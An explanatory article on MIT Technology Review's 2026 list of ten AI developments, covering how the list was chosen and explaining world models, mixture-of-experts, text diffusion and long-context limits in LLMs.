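# MIT Technology Review's "10 Things That Matter in AI Right Now" (2026)

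## What is the list, and how were its ten entries chosen?

*10 Things That Matter in AI Right Now* is an annual list of the ten developments in artificial intelligence (AI) that reporters and editors at the American magazine MIT Technology Review consider most important. The first edition came out on 21 April 2026. Some of its entries are technical, such as the search for better chatbots and for robots that learn from recordings of people. Others concern fraud, warfare, the strategy of Chinese AI companies and public protest against AI.

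MIT Technology Review was founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1899. It prints an issue every two months and runs the EmTech conferences. The entries on the list are short pieces of journalism, chosen according to the judgment of a group of specialist reporters in the spring of 2026. Most of the evidence for their claims is in the studies, company announcements and documents on which the articles draw.

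### The older list and the reason for a second

In the introduction to MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2018* (2018), the editors wrote that they had made a list of ten technologies every year since 2001. They acknowledged that "breakthrough" could be defined loosely, since some of their picks were not yet widely used, while others were close to going on sale. They were looking for a technology, or a collection of technologies, that would have "a profound effect on our lives". The 2018 choices included 3-D metal printing, artificial embryos and "dueling neural networks", a technique in which two AI systems improve by competing, one producing fakes and the other trying to spot them.

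The magazine chose that list informally. David Rotman, then one of its editors, explained in Digital Trends' *MIT Technology Review predicts the 10 breakthrough technologies of 2020* (2020) that the magazine asked each writer and editor which advances of the past year had been the most important on their beat.

Because the older list covers all of technology, AI has to share it with medicine, energy, space and much else. The latest edition, MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), appeared in the January/February 2026 issue, and four of its ten places went to AI:

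- AI companions, chatbots with which people form friendships or romantic attachments
- mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out what happens inside an AI system when it produces an answer
- generative coding, the use of AI to write software
- hyperscale data centers, the very large computing sites on which AI runs

Four is a large share for one field, but it left out most of what the magazine's AI reporters were writing about. Amy Nordrum, executive editor for operations, gave the reason for a separate list in an interview printed in TechTarget's *Q&A* (2026). So much was happening in AI, Nordrum said, that the editors expected the same exercise to be useful there. They valued it partly for its effect on their own work, since choosing ten of anything obliges a newsroom to step back from daily news and ask what will have the most impact. (The magazine also picks ten climate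 technology companies each year.)

None of the four AI entries from January has its own entry on the April list. Coding appears only as something AI agents do, and data centers appear as something people protest against. The two lists are best read together, because the absence of AI companions and interpretability from the April list doesn't show that the editors thought them unimportant.

### From proposals to a final ten

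The magazine's AI reporters and editors first proposed candidates from their own coverage. Nordrum told TechTarget that they brainstormed together about big-picture trends, recent advances and the main ways the technology was changing. The newsroom then discussed the candidates and narrowed them to ten. MIT Technology Review's press release (2026) describes the same steps in grander terms, as "rigorous editorial debate" and a careful choice of the developments most critical to understanding AI, its effects and its direction.

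All this is close to what Rotman had described six years earlier. The bigger change was in what could qualify. In *10 Things That Matter in AI Right Now*, the short page that introduces the entries, Nordrum (2026) allows for "technologies, emerging trends, bold ideas, and powerful movements". By a rough count, only four of the final ten name a kind of AI system or a way of building one: world models, LLMs+, agent orchestration and artificial scientists. Humanoid data is a method of gathering material for robots to learn from. The remaining five are a business strategy, three uses of AI that can hurt people, and a social movement. Niall Firth, executive editor for the newsroom, said in the press release that these were the things the reporting team was "excited and worried about in the year ahead", and a good part of the list is there because of the worry.

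Discussion also shaped the entries themselves. Firth told TechTarget that LLMs+ began with three of the editors and reporters, who were each looking at a different candidate to follow large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. As they talked, the candidates increasingly seemed to be additions to LLMs rather than replacements, so they merged the ideas into one entry and coined a name for it. "LLMs+" is not the name of a research field, and grouping these ideas together was the magazine's judgment.

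The line between two other entries, scams and deepfakes, is also a matter of judgment. Deepfakes are AI-generated images, video or recordings that show real people doing or saying things they did not. TechTarget's interviewer, Olivia Wisbey, asked why each deserved a place. Nordrum granted that one was "kind of a subset of the other", since some scams use a deepfaked voice, for example that of a relative who claims to be in jail and needs money. Firth said that deepfakes are used to target a person, often a woman or a political figure, while scams are used to get money. Nordrum added that many AI-assisted scams, such as better-written fraudulent emails, involve no deepfake at all. The distinction holds up reasonably well, though a stricter editor could have merged the two and made room for another entry.

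Neither the press release nor the interview includes a list of rejected candidates, a scoring system or a definition of what it means to "matter", and neither mentions outside experts taking part in the choice. That is normal for a magazine, but it means an outsider cannot check how close the eleventh candidate came to making the list, or whether a different group of reporters would have chosen similarly.

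### Launch, format and order

Nordrum and Firth presented the list on 21 April 2026 at EmTech AI, the magazine's conference on AI in business, which ran until 23 April on the MIT campus and online. MIT Technology Review (2026) described the conference, then in its fourteenth year, as being for "executives, researchers, and innovators". MIT Technology Review's *Exclusive First Look* (2026) shows the session scheduled from 4:35 to 4:55 p.m., which allowed about two minutes per entry. The magazine published the list on its website the same day and sent out the press release on 22 April.

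The full package is only for subscribers. MIT Technology Review says it includes an article on each of the ten entries, two "bonus stories" about broader trends and a recording of the session. The list therefore also helps to sell subscriptions and conference tickets. This gives the publisher a reason to call it "definitive", as the press release does, but no obvious reason to favor one entry over another.

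One of the two extra pieces is an essay by Mat Honan, the editor in chief, on "AI malaise", the magazine's name for a common mood of being both overwhelmed and underwhelmed by AI. The other is an essay on privacy and AI agents. Both appear with the ten entries in a Japanese edition from July 2026, MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIの10大潮流［2026年版］* (roughly "Ten major currents in AI, 2026 edition"). The privacy essay's headline in that edition describes privacy as at the edge of a cliff while AI agents break down its last stronghold.

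The Japanese edition also numbers the entries from 01 to 10, and TechTarget lists them in the same order. The numbers are probably labels rather than a ranking. The magazine's press release names four of the entries, starting with world models and the new war room (numbers four and five in the Japanese edition), and mentions humanoid data (number one) later. When Wisbey asked the editors which entries stood out, Firth chose LLMs+ (number two) and Nordrum chose China's open source bet (number eight), and neither mentioned an order of importance.

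### The ten entries

The table keeps the Japanese numbering and condenses its claims from the press release, TechTarget's account of the conference session and the magazine's articles. The Nobel Prize remark in the entry on artificial scientists comes from the list page, as excerpted in *10 Things That Matter in AI Right Now* (2026) by The AI Brief, an automated news digest.

| No. | Entry | The magazine's claim in brief |
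|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanoid data | Robotics companies are collecting recordings of human movement on a large scale to train human-shaped robots, with no guarantee of success. |
| 2 | LLMs+ | What comes after LLMs is better LLMs, cheaper to run and able to work through problems that take people days or weeks. |
| 3 | Supercharged scams | AI makes crime easier, from fraudulent emails to the exploitation of software bugs. |
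| 4 | World models | Systems that understand the external world may overcome some limits of LLMs and bring AI into physical settings. |
| 5 | The new war room | Commanders now take advice from generative AI seriously, and it is changing how armed forces share intelligence and make lethal decisions. |
| 6 | Weaponized deepfakes | Deepfakes are becoming more realistic and more dangerous, and the damage to society may be permanent. |
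| 7 | Agent orchestration | Early AI agents worked alone; teams of cooperating agents will pursue far more complex goals. |
| 8 | China's open source bet | DeepSeek was only the start: a wave of Chinese companies now builds open models and exports the approach. |
| 9 | Artificial scientists | AI agents may come to form hypotheses and design experiments themselves, and some people expect work worthy of a Nobel Prize. |
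| 10 | Resistance | Anger over jobs, data centers and the ethics of AI is feeding a growing protest movement. |

James O'Donnell, who covers AI and hardware, wrote the article on humanoid data, and Will Douglas Heaven, the senior editor for AI, wrote the one on LLMs+. Nordrum credited the reporting of Caiwei Chen, the magazine's China reporter, for the entry on open models. After the launch, the magazine promoted entries individually. Its weekday newsletter, *The Download* (2026), featured O'Donnell's article on 30 April.

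Some of the claims are easier to test than others. Robotics companies buy recordings of people doing housework, which a reporter can verify now. The claim that better LLMs will follow today's LLMs is a rather safe forecast, since almost any successor that processes language could count as an improved LLM. The claim that deepfakes have a permanent effect on society is harder to test, because nobody can observe in 2026 that the effect will last.

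### Basic concepts

Most of the entries involve **large language models** (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, loosely inspired by the connections between brain cells. Developers first train it on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. They then train it to follow instructions, for example by showing it good answers and rewarding the answers people prefer.

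The pieces of text are called **tokens**, and each is a word or part of a word. A system might treat "cat" as one token and split "unbelievable" into three. The MIT Technology Review Japan edition of Heaven's article equates a million tokens with a stack of several books.

Given some text, an LLM assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the tokens so far are x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, the model computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for each possible next token xₜ. To write a reply, the software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

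The adjustable numbers are the model's **parameters**, also called weights. A straight line, y = wx + b, has two parameters, w and b, and fitting the line to a set of points means finding good values for both. An LLM has billions. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion.

Training is the search for good parameter values. The computer shows the model a passage from the **training data**, the examples it learns from, and checks the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty for each token is −ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The computer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this for an enormous number of passages. The model picks up the rules of grammar and facts such as the capital of France because they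 help it predict text, without anyone programming them in.

O'Donnell writes in the Japanese edition that AI companies trained LLMs on all the text they could gather or, as some people would say, steal. Text was plentiful because people had already put so much of it on the internet. There was no comparable store of data on human body movements, and the humanoid data entry starts from that shortage.

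An **agent** is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or laboratory equipment. Most current agents consist of an LLM inside a loop. If someone asks an agent to repair a faulty program, for example, the LLM writes a command to run the program's tests. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the LLM's input. The LLM uses any error message to write a correction, then writes a command to run the tests again. This repeats until the tests pass or the agent stops without fixing the program. An agent can act on a mistake, for example by deleting a file or sending an email, whereas a chatbot's mistake produces a wrong sentence, which the user may notice.

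An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. With a closed model, users send their text to the developer's servers, so the developer can raise the price, block a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, a company with suitable hardware can keep its data in-house and train the model further for its own purposes, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. People often call such models "open source", as the magazine does in the title of its entry on China. Strictly speaking, that term implies more than releasing the parameters. Many developers who do so keep the training data to themselves, and without it an outsider can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

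## What is a world model, and why do researchers want one?

A **world model** is a system's internal representation of its surroundings, which lets it predict what will happen next, including after its own actions. Grace Huckins's entry for the magazine presents world models as a way around some limits of LLMs. Huckins relies on a 2024 study of neural networks that gave almost flawless taxi directions in Manhattan but seemed to have a very inaccurate map of it. In September 2026 a second group looked inside one of those networks and found an accurate map after all, which weakens Huckins's argument but does not refute it.

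### Definition and origins

Most proposed uses involve the physical world. Fortune (2026) gives the examples of a self-driving car that must predict what happens if a child runs into the street, and of doctors simulating a surgery before they cut.

Let sₜ be the state of the surroundings at time t (where every object is, how fast it is moving and so on), and let aₜ be the agent's action. A world model is a learned function f that predicts the next state:

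ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. When the outcome is uncertain, the model gives a probability for each possible next state, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). An LLM's prediction of the next token has much the same form, but a world model predicts the agent's surroundings, and its prediction depends on what the agent does.

An agent can use f to compare actions before taking any. Suppose a robot has to clear a cup that stands in its path, 10 centimeters from the edge of a table. The software gives f three possible actions: push the cup 5 centimeters toward the edge, push it 15 centimeters, or lift it aside. The model predicts that the first would leave the cup in the way, the second would knock it to the floor, and the third would clear the path, so the robot lifts the cup. For longer tasks, the software feeds each predicted state back into f along with the next action. Small errors then build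 up, which limits how far ahead the agent can usefully plan.

No real agent sees the full state. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) explains that a robot receives only observations, such as camera frames, and has to work out the rest. The essay comes from World Labs, a startup that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024. It traces the phrase "world model" to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Researchers brought the idea into neural networks in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

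David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the world model its modern form in *World Models* (2018). One network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers. A second learned to predict the next list from the current one and the player's action. A third, very small network chose the actions. For a game about dodging fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the third network entirely in a simulation generated by the second, and it then played the real game well. In some runs, however, the third network learned to exploit errors in the simulation, which is still a problem with world models. It moved in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, but this didn't work in the real game. Making the predictions more random reduced the problem.

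The term has since become much broader. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says it now stands for everything current AI systems lack, according to 蒋 (2026) in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (roughly "Chasing general AI, world models advance on several fronts"). Mitchell adds that researchers don't know how much of the world such a model needs to include. The main products and projects of 2026 follow three quite different designs.

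### Interactive video: Genie 3

In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turns a typed description into a scene the user can move around in. The scene runs at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for several minutes, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Genie 3 generates one frame at a time from earlier frames and the user's input, much as an LLM generates one token at a time. In symbols, it estimates P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ), where each x is a frame and aₜ is the user's latest input.

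Genie 3 draws on up to a minute of earlier detail, or about 1,440 frames at 24 frames per second. If a user paints a wall, walks off and comes back, the paint is still there only if the earlier frames influence the new ones, because Genie 3 doesn't store the wall itself. Users can also type changes into a running scene. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* calls these "promptable world events" and mentions their use for counterfactuals, which explore how a situation would have developed if something had been different.

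World Labs classes Genie 3 as a "renderer", a system that outputs "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated street can look right from above but turn out to be incoherent when someone tries to drive down it. The point is fair, and although World Labs sells a competing approach, it puts its own real-time video model in the same class. A robot that learns to grip objects in generated video may learn from contacts that no real hand could make.

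Genie 4 followed in October 2026, with sound and characters that speak. According to gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026), Google's Gemini models work in the background to keep the simulation consistent, but long sessions still produce visible flaws. Gangwar's *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026) lists more realistic physics among the improvements. At first only selected testers could use Genie 4. Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, as Rivas and Kumar announced in *Genie 4 is now available* (2026).

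### Explicit 3D scenes: Marble

Marble, from World Labs, produces a three-dimensional scene as a file. According to World Labs' *Marble* (2025), users can supply text, photographs, video or a rough layout of boxes and planes, then edit, enlarge and export the resulting scene. Marble generates anything missing from the input, such as the wall behind the camera.

The most detailed export format is a set of **Gaussian splats**. A splat is a semitransparent blob with a position, a color, an opacity and a size in each direction. It is called Gaussian because it fades from its center along a bell curve. A full-resolution Marble world has 2 million splats and a light version has 500,000, according to Radiance Fields' *World Labs Formally Launches Marble, A Generative World Model*.

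To draw a pixel, the computer follows a line from the camera into the scene and blends the splats it meets, nearest first. If the i-th splat has color cᵢ and opacity αᵢ at that point, the pixel's color is

C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

If a red splat with opacity 0.6 is in front of a blue one with opacity 0.5, the pixel is 60% red and 20% blue, and the remaining 20% comes from whatever is behind them. The calculation is fast, and the scene stays consistent from every angle because the splats don't change when the camera moves.

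A cloud of blobs has no hard surfaces, so a simulated ball would fall through a table made of blobs. Marble therefore also exports "collider meshes", coarse surfaces built from triangles that a physics program can use to calculate collisions. Under the formal definition above, Marble provides a state s but no f, so the separate physics program has to calculate what an action does. World Labs named interactivity as something for future models.

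### Abstract prediction: JEPA

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks that predicting every pixel is a mistake. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will flutter, and a driver doesn't need to. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of what comes next. He proposed it in a 2022 position paper. According to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, he argued there that people cope with unfamiliar situations because they learn internal models of how the world works.

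In training, the computer hides part of a video. Let x be the visible part and y the hidden part. An encoder E, which is a neural network, turns x into a list of numbers E(x). A second encoder Ē does the same for y. A predictor P then tries to get from the first list to the second, with a note z saying which part is missing. The training objective is to make this error small:

L = ‖P(E(x), z) − Ē(y)‖

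The bars denote the distance between the two lists. Since the error involves no pixels, the encoders can drop details that nobody could predict.

If both encoders output the same list for every video, the error is zero but the system has learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. A common remedy is to adjust only E and P directly and make Ē a slow-moving average of past versions of E. Another is to add a penalty when the outputs vary too little.

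For robot control, z represents an action. The software encodes a photograph of the goal, tries many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time. That was striking for so little robot data, although the tasks were short and simple.

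LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). One of its researchers, Pascale Fung (冯雁), argues that JEPA has a structural advantage over models that generate images, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. The reasoning is plausible, but outsiders have little to test it on. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting, names AMI Labs as a leading example of the field's secrecy.

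### Simulated worlds for training robots

The most immediate commercial reason to build world models is to give robots practice. Companies also train robots on recordings of human movement, which the list's humanoid data entry covers, and on **teleoperation**, in which a person controls a robot at a distance while the company records the result. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* argues that robotics companies can't afford to rely on teleoperation alone. In a world model, a simulated robot can fail thousands of times without breaking anything.

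World Labs built much of this into Atlas, a model it announced in September 2026. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes simulations of two large spaces that its staff had filmed with a phone. Atlas reconstructed each space from 24 frames of the video and generated the images and depth readings that a simulated robot's sensors would have received as it moved through the space. For tasks with objects, developers build a simulation from a few recordings and change the objects, lighting and background to give the robot more varied practice.

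On seven standard tests of 3D reconstruction, Atlas had an average error of about 2.5%, compared with 2.9% for the best specialist model. Human raters preferred its camera movements to those of five video generators in 75% to 94% of comparisons. This comparison favored Atlas, as World Labs acknowledges, because Atlas received the exact camera path and the others received only a description in words. Neither test measures whether training a robot in a generated world improves its performance in the real world.

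Engineers call the difference the **sim-to-real gap**. World Labs concedes that the gap persists and that generated scenes add a new risk, since a shape can look correct but have the wrong scale or surfaces that cut through each other. A robot trained in such a scene may learn to exploit the error, as Ha and Schmidhuber's player did. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes one response to the gap, work by Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues on a world model that adjusts while it plans, for example when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected.

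World Labs acknowledges in its June essay that almost all the impressive demonstrations of robot planning in the previous two years took place in tightly controlled laboratories, with few objects and short tasks.

### Money and products in 2026

Investors are funding world-model companies without waiting for stronger evidence. In February, World Labs raised $1 billion from backers including the chip companies AMD and Nvidia and the design software company Autodesk, which contributed $200 million, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026). AMI Labs raised about as much in its first funding round in March, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, The Deep View reported.

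World Labs bought SceniX, a robotics company, in July. In September, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) presents the deal as part of AMD's competition with Nvidia. World Labs had announced Atlas a few weeks before the deal, opening the model only to selected partners. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reported in November that the purchase was complete and that Li had become AMD's chief scientist.

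Larger companies were also working on world models. When OpenAI first showed its video generator Sora in 2024, it described such systems as a path to simulators of the physical world. In 2026 it gave up the Sora app and moved the team to world simulation for robotics. Olson (2026) noted in *ChatGPT and Claude?* that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent each released a world model in the roughly two weeks around the publication of the magazine's list. Tencent made its model, HY-World 2.0, open source.

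By December 2026, people could buy or download tools that generate explorable scenes, and robot developers could practice in some of those scenes. The more ambitious hope is that world models will gain a general understanding of the physical world that LLMs lack. The argument that LLMs lack this understanding rests partly on the taxi study.

### How good directions can hide a bad map

Consider a town with six intersections. A park separates B from E, so no street joins them.

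```
A --- B --- C
|           |
D --- E --- F
```

Suppose a navigation program has correctly learned from past trips that the way from A to F is east, east, south, but its internal map also contains a street from B to E that does not exist. Nobody will notice the error as long as drivers follow the usual route. But if roadworks block the way from B to C, the program will send the driver south from B into the park. The correct route is back to A, then south, east and east.

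A sharper test can expose the error without closing any roads. Suppose two trips are headed to D, one from F and one from C. The first goes west, and the second goes south, then west. Both are now at E with the same destination, so the same moves are legal for both. If the program allows a turn north on one trip but not the other, it has failed to treat them as being in the same place.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this for Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southeast". They then trained networks of the type used in LLMs to predict the next turn. One learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31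 million routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third from 91 million routes that wandered at random.

All three networks did very well by the usual measures. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. The researchers then applied the same-place test, on which a perfect map scores 1, and also forced random detours on 1% of turns.

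| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same-place test | Valid trips with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 69% |
| Shortest, with noise | about 100% | 0.05 | 52% |
| Random wandering | about 100% | 0.50 | 99% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the third network's routes. It had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

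They use a variant of Connect 4 to explain why legal moves are such weak evidence. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

### Evidence from inside the networks

Some earlier work had suggested the opposite. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on written records of Othello games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could tell which squares held which pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they edited those numbers as if a piece had changed color, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The network was evidently using a representation of the board to predict moves.

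Vafa and colleagues ran their own tests on the Othello networks. The network trained on artificially generated games passed, playing almost perfectly even after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed at once. As with the taxis, varied and partly aimless examples taught more about the underlying structure than expert ones did, because experts rarely reach the odd positions that would reveal the rest of it.

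Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, applied the Othello approach to the taxi network trained on random wandering. They found an internal pattern for nearly every intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections they could read the taxi's position correctly at least nine times in ten. In 89% of cases, they could also recover which intersection a given turn leads to. When they edited the network's internal numbers to "teleport" the taxi elsewhere, the network usually gave the right turn for the new location.

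Beckmann and colleagues attribute the same network's failures on the tests to a loss of position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and when a long trip is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then dominate, and the network picks a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so some of the failures remain unexplained.

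This is strong evidence that bad routes don't necessarily mean a network has a bad map. But the original conclusion that the networks had bad maps still seems right for the other two, which were trained on shortest routes, with or without noise. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in them.

### Can language models get there alone?

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun calls LLMs a dead end. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, makes a milder case. He told 蒋's source that nobody designed LLMs for everyday physical jobs such as folding clothes. Text describes the world secondhand, and it leaves out most of the information about weight and slipperiness that a person or robot needs to hold a wet glass.

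The taxi study offers less support for this than it first appears to. Its networks learned only from turns, not from ordinary text. Two of the three learned poor maps, but the third learned a good one only by predicting the next token, so that training method does not rule out a world model. The data matter a great deal, though, and the skeptics may have a point about text, because people mostly write down what is useful or interesting and seldom record the equivalent of aimless wandering.

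Tests on actual LLMs have had mixed results. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about who sits where. It solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on the same-place test, often accepting different continuations after sets of clues that meant the same thing. GPT-4 is now old, and more recent studies that Beckmann and colleagues cite have found representations of space inside language models. But Lepori and colleagues (2026) found that models can build a representation from the text they are given and then fail to use it. This resembles the taxi network's problem and suggests that models that seem to lack knowledge sometimes have it but fail to apply it.

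Changing the training objective may help. Beckmann and colleagues examined a smaller taxi network that had also learned to predict its own next internal state, an idea similar to JEPA. They could recover 95% of street connections from it, compared with 82% from a similar network without that training. The extra training improved its driving only slightly.

It is becoming hard to say what counts as an LLM alone, because some systems now combine LLMs, or their methods, with other kinds of model. Genie 4 uses Gemini models to keep its worlds coherent, and Atlas combines the step-by-step generation of an LLM with techniques from video models. The claim that text is not enough looks right for robots, which also need data on forces and motion. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that LLMs are a dead end even when developers train them on video and actions and connect them to simulators.

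## What comes after today's large language models?

In the LLMs+ entry, Will Douglas Heaven predicts that the next big thing after LLMs will be "more LLMs. But better." The goal he describes is a model that can work alone, without losing track, on problems that would take people days or weeks. Such a model has to read and write a great deal of text, so it must be cheap to run and stay accurate as the text gets longer. The forecast still looked right in December 2026, though the best-documented gains came from better training data and from **reinforcement learning**, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed.

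### Mixture of experts

An ordinary LLM uses every parameter to process every token. A **mixture of experts** splits much of the network into smaller sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Developers have adopted this technique more widely than any other in Heaven's entry.

A small component called the router selects the experts. Let x be the list of numbers that represents the current token. The router computes a score sᵢ for each expert i and keeps the k experts with the highest scores, a set we can call T. It then turns their scores into weights that add up to 1:

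gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ∈T exp(sⱼ)

The output is the weighted sum of the results from the selected experts:

y = Σᵢ∈T gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

If k is 2 and the two best scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The model doesn't run the remaining experts on that token.

Suppose a model has 64 experts of 1 billion parameters each, uses two per token, and has another 4 billion parameters that every token passes through. It has 64 + 4 = 68 billion parameters in total, but only 2 + 4 = 6 billion are active for each token. By the usual rule of thumb of two arithmetic operations per active parameter, processing a token takes about 12 billion operations instead of 136 billion. All 68 billion parameters still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

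According to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment on published training methods, leading Chinese open-weight models have used 256 experts, with eight active per token, plus one shared expert, and later designs have grown to 384. Training so many experts is difficult because if the router happens to choose a few of them more often early on, those few get more training and become still more likely to be chosen. One remedy is to add a small adjustable bonus to the scores of experts that are chosen too rarely.

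Heaven describes the experts as specialists in different types of task, but the developers of Mixtral, an open-weight model, looked for specialization by subject in 2024 and found little evidence of it. Their router seemed to respond more to the form of the text, such as indentation in computer code, than to its topic.

### Writing many tokens at once

An ordinary LLM runs once for every token of its reply. **Text diffusion** avoids this with a method from image generators, which start from random static and clean up all the pixels together over a series of steps.

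Words can't change gradually the way colors can. There is nothing in between "cat" and "dog", as Stefano Ermon, a Stanford researcher who founded the startup Inception, points out in MIT Technology Review's August 2026 survey, *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs*. One common solution is to use blanks in place of static. In training, the computer hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from almost none to all of them, and the network learns to restore them. To write a reply, the software starts with a row of blanks. The network computes probabilities for every blank at once, the software fills in those where one token is clearly the most likely, and the network runs again on the partly filled text.

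An ordinary LLM needs 1,000 runs to write 1,000 tokens, while a diffusion model that fills 20 blanks per run needs 50. The extra text in each diffusion run adds less time than one might expect, because a chip producing one token at a time spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory.

Filling several blanks at once can produce nonsense. If a sentence about an American city ends in two blanks, "New York" and "Los Angeles" may both be likely, and a program that chooses each word separately can end up with "New Angeles". Filling fewer blanks per run makes such errors rarer, but the program loses some of its speed.

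In 2024 Ermon and two colleagues trained a diffusion model that matched GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and ran 10 times faster. Inception now claims that its Mercury 2 performs as well as some GPT-4 models from 2023 and is also 10 times faster. Google has built a prototype called Diffusion Gemma. The speed is useful for large volumes of simple jobs, but a model that performs at a 2023 level is far from able to work for days on a hard problem.

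### Why long inputs are expensive

A model's **context window** is the amount of text or other input it can take in at once. Heaven writes that windows held several thousand tokens a couple of years ago and now hold up to a million. The change began a little earlier than that, since Google was already offering a million tokens to some Gemini users in early 2024. An agent can fill even a large window, because everything it reads, every command it runs and every note it writes to itself goes in.

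Nearly all LLMs are **transformers**, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, lets each token draw on information from earlier ones. For each token i, the network computes a list of d numbers qᵢ, which represents what the token is looking for, and another list kᵢ, which represents what it has to offer. The weight that token i gives to an earlier token j is

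aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The model has to do this for every pair of tokens, and n tokens form about n²/2 pairs. That is 50 million pairs for 10,000 tokens and 200 million for 20,000, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. A million tokens form 500 billion pairs. The survey gives 50 million as the number of multiplications for a document of 10,000 words, but the real figure is far higher, because each comparison takes many multiplications and the model repeats the whole procedure in every layer.

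One way to reduce computation is to use fewer tokens for the same text. In October 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tried this by turning pages of text into images. An image token can carry the content of several words because it is a list of numbers that can take any values, whereas a text token has to come from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek's model, DeepSeek-OCR, compressed each page into a small number of image tokens and then tried to reproduce the original text. It got about 97% of the text right with up to 10 text tokens per image token, but only about 60% with 20.

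At a compression ratio of 10 to one, a passage of 100,000 tokens shrinks to 10,000, and the number of comparisons between tokens falls by a factor of 100. But an accuracy of 97% leaves about 30 errors in every 1,000 tokens, which may be tolerable in an old conversation but disastrous in a contract. The test also measured copying, which is easier than reasoning about the compressed text. DeepSeek suggested storing older parts of a conversation at lower resolution, so that they blur with age as human memories do.

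### Why reliability falls

A bigger context window does not guarantee that a model will use its contents well, partly because attention weights must add up to 1 however many tokens share them. If the one token that matters scores 10 points higher than every other token before the exponential, it gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000, and only 2% among a million. This example is simplified, since real models have many attention mechanisms running side by side and can learn larger gaps, but their tokens still compete for weight. Long tasks also give errors more chances to build up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

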